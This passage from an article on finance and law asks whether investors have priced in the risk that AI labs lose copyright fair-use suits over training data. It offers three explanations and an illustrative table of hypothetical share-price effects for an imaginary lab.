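One possible explanation for investors' calm is that legal costs really are small next to growth. Anthropic added $33 billion of annualized revenue between February and May 2026. At its May ratio of valuation to revenue, about six hours of growth at that pace added as much value as the Bartz settlement cost. This comparison works for any legal cost of a known size, but it is little help in judging a ruling that would limit the growth itself.

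The second possibility is that investors have already lowered the price of the labs to account for legal risk, as Buyer describes, but outsiders can't see the discount because nobody knows what the labs would be worth without the lawsuits. Johnson & Johnson's shares rose after it lost in court, which shows that investors can price in a legal loss beforehand.

Investors may instead be ignoring the legal risk, as many Bayer shareholders seem to have done before the first Roundup verdict. Index funds hold shares regardless of lawsuits, and an investor who plans to sell within a year has little reason to study an appeal that could take six years. An unlikely disaster is also easy to leave out of a forecast, especially when the last several warnings were not followed by losses for shareholders.

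A final ruling on whether training is fair use would help to separate these explanations. If investors think the labs will lose with probability *p*, and a loss would cost one lab *L*, they should already have subtracted *p* × *L* from its value. A win would then raise its value by *p* × *L*, and a loss would lower it by (1 − *p*) × *L*. The table applies this to an imaginary lab with invented figures.

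| Explanation | Cost of losing | Probability investors assume | If the lab wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is small | $5 billion | 25% | +$1.25 billion | −$3.75 billion |
| Investors have priced it in | $200 billion | 25% | +$50 billion | −$150 billion |
| Investors are ignoring it | $200 billion | 0% | No change | −$200 billion |

If the lab won its case and its shares barely moved, investors might have correctly judged the risk to be small, or they might never have considered it. If it lost, a small fall would suggest they had judged correctly, while a large one could mean either that they had underestimated the risk or that they had never considered it. Analysts would learn more from the share prices of several listed companies in the minutes after the ruling, before other news could affect them.
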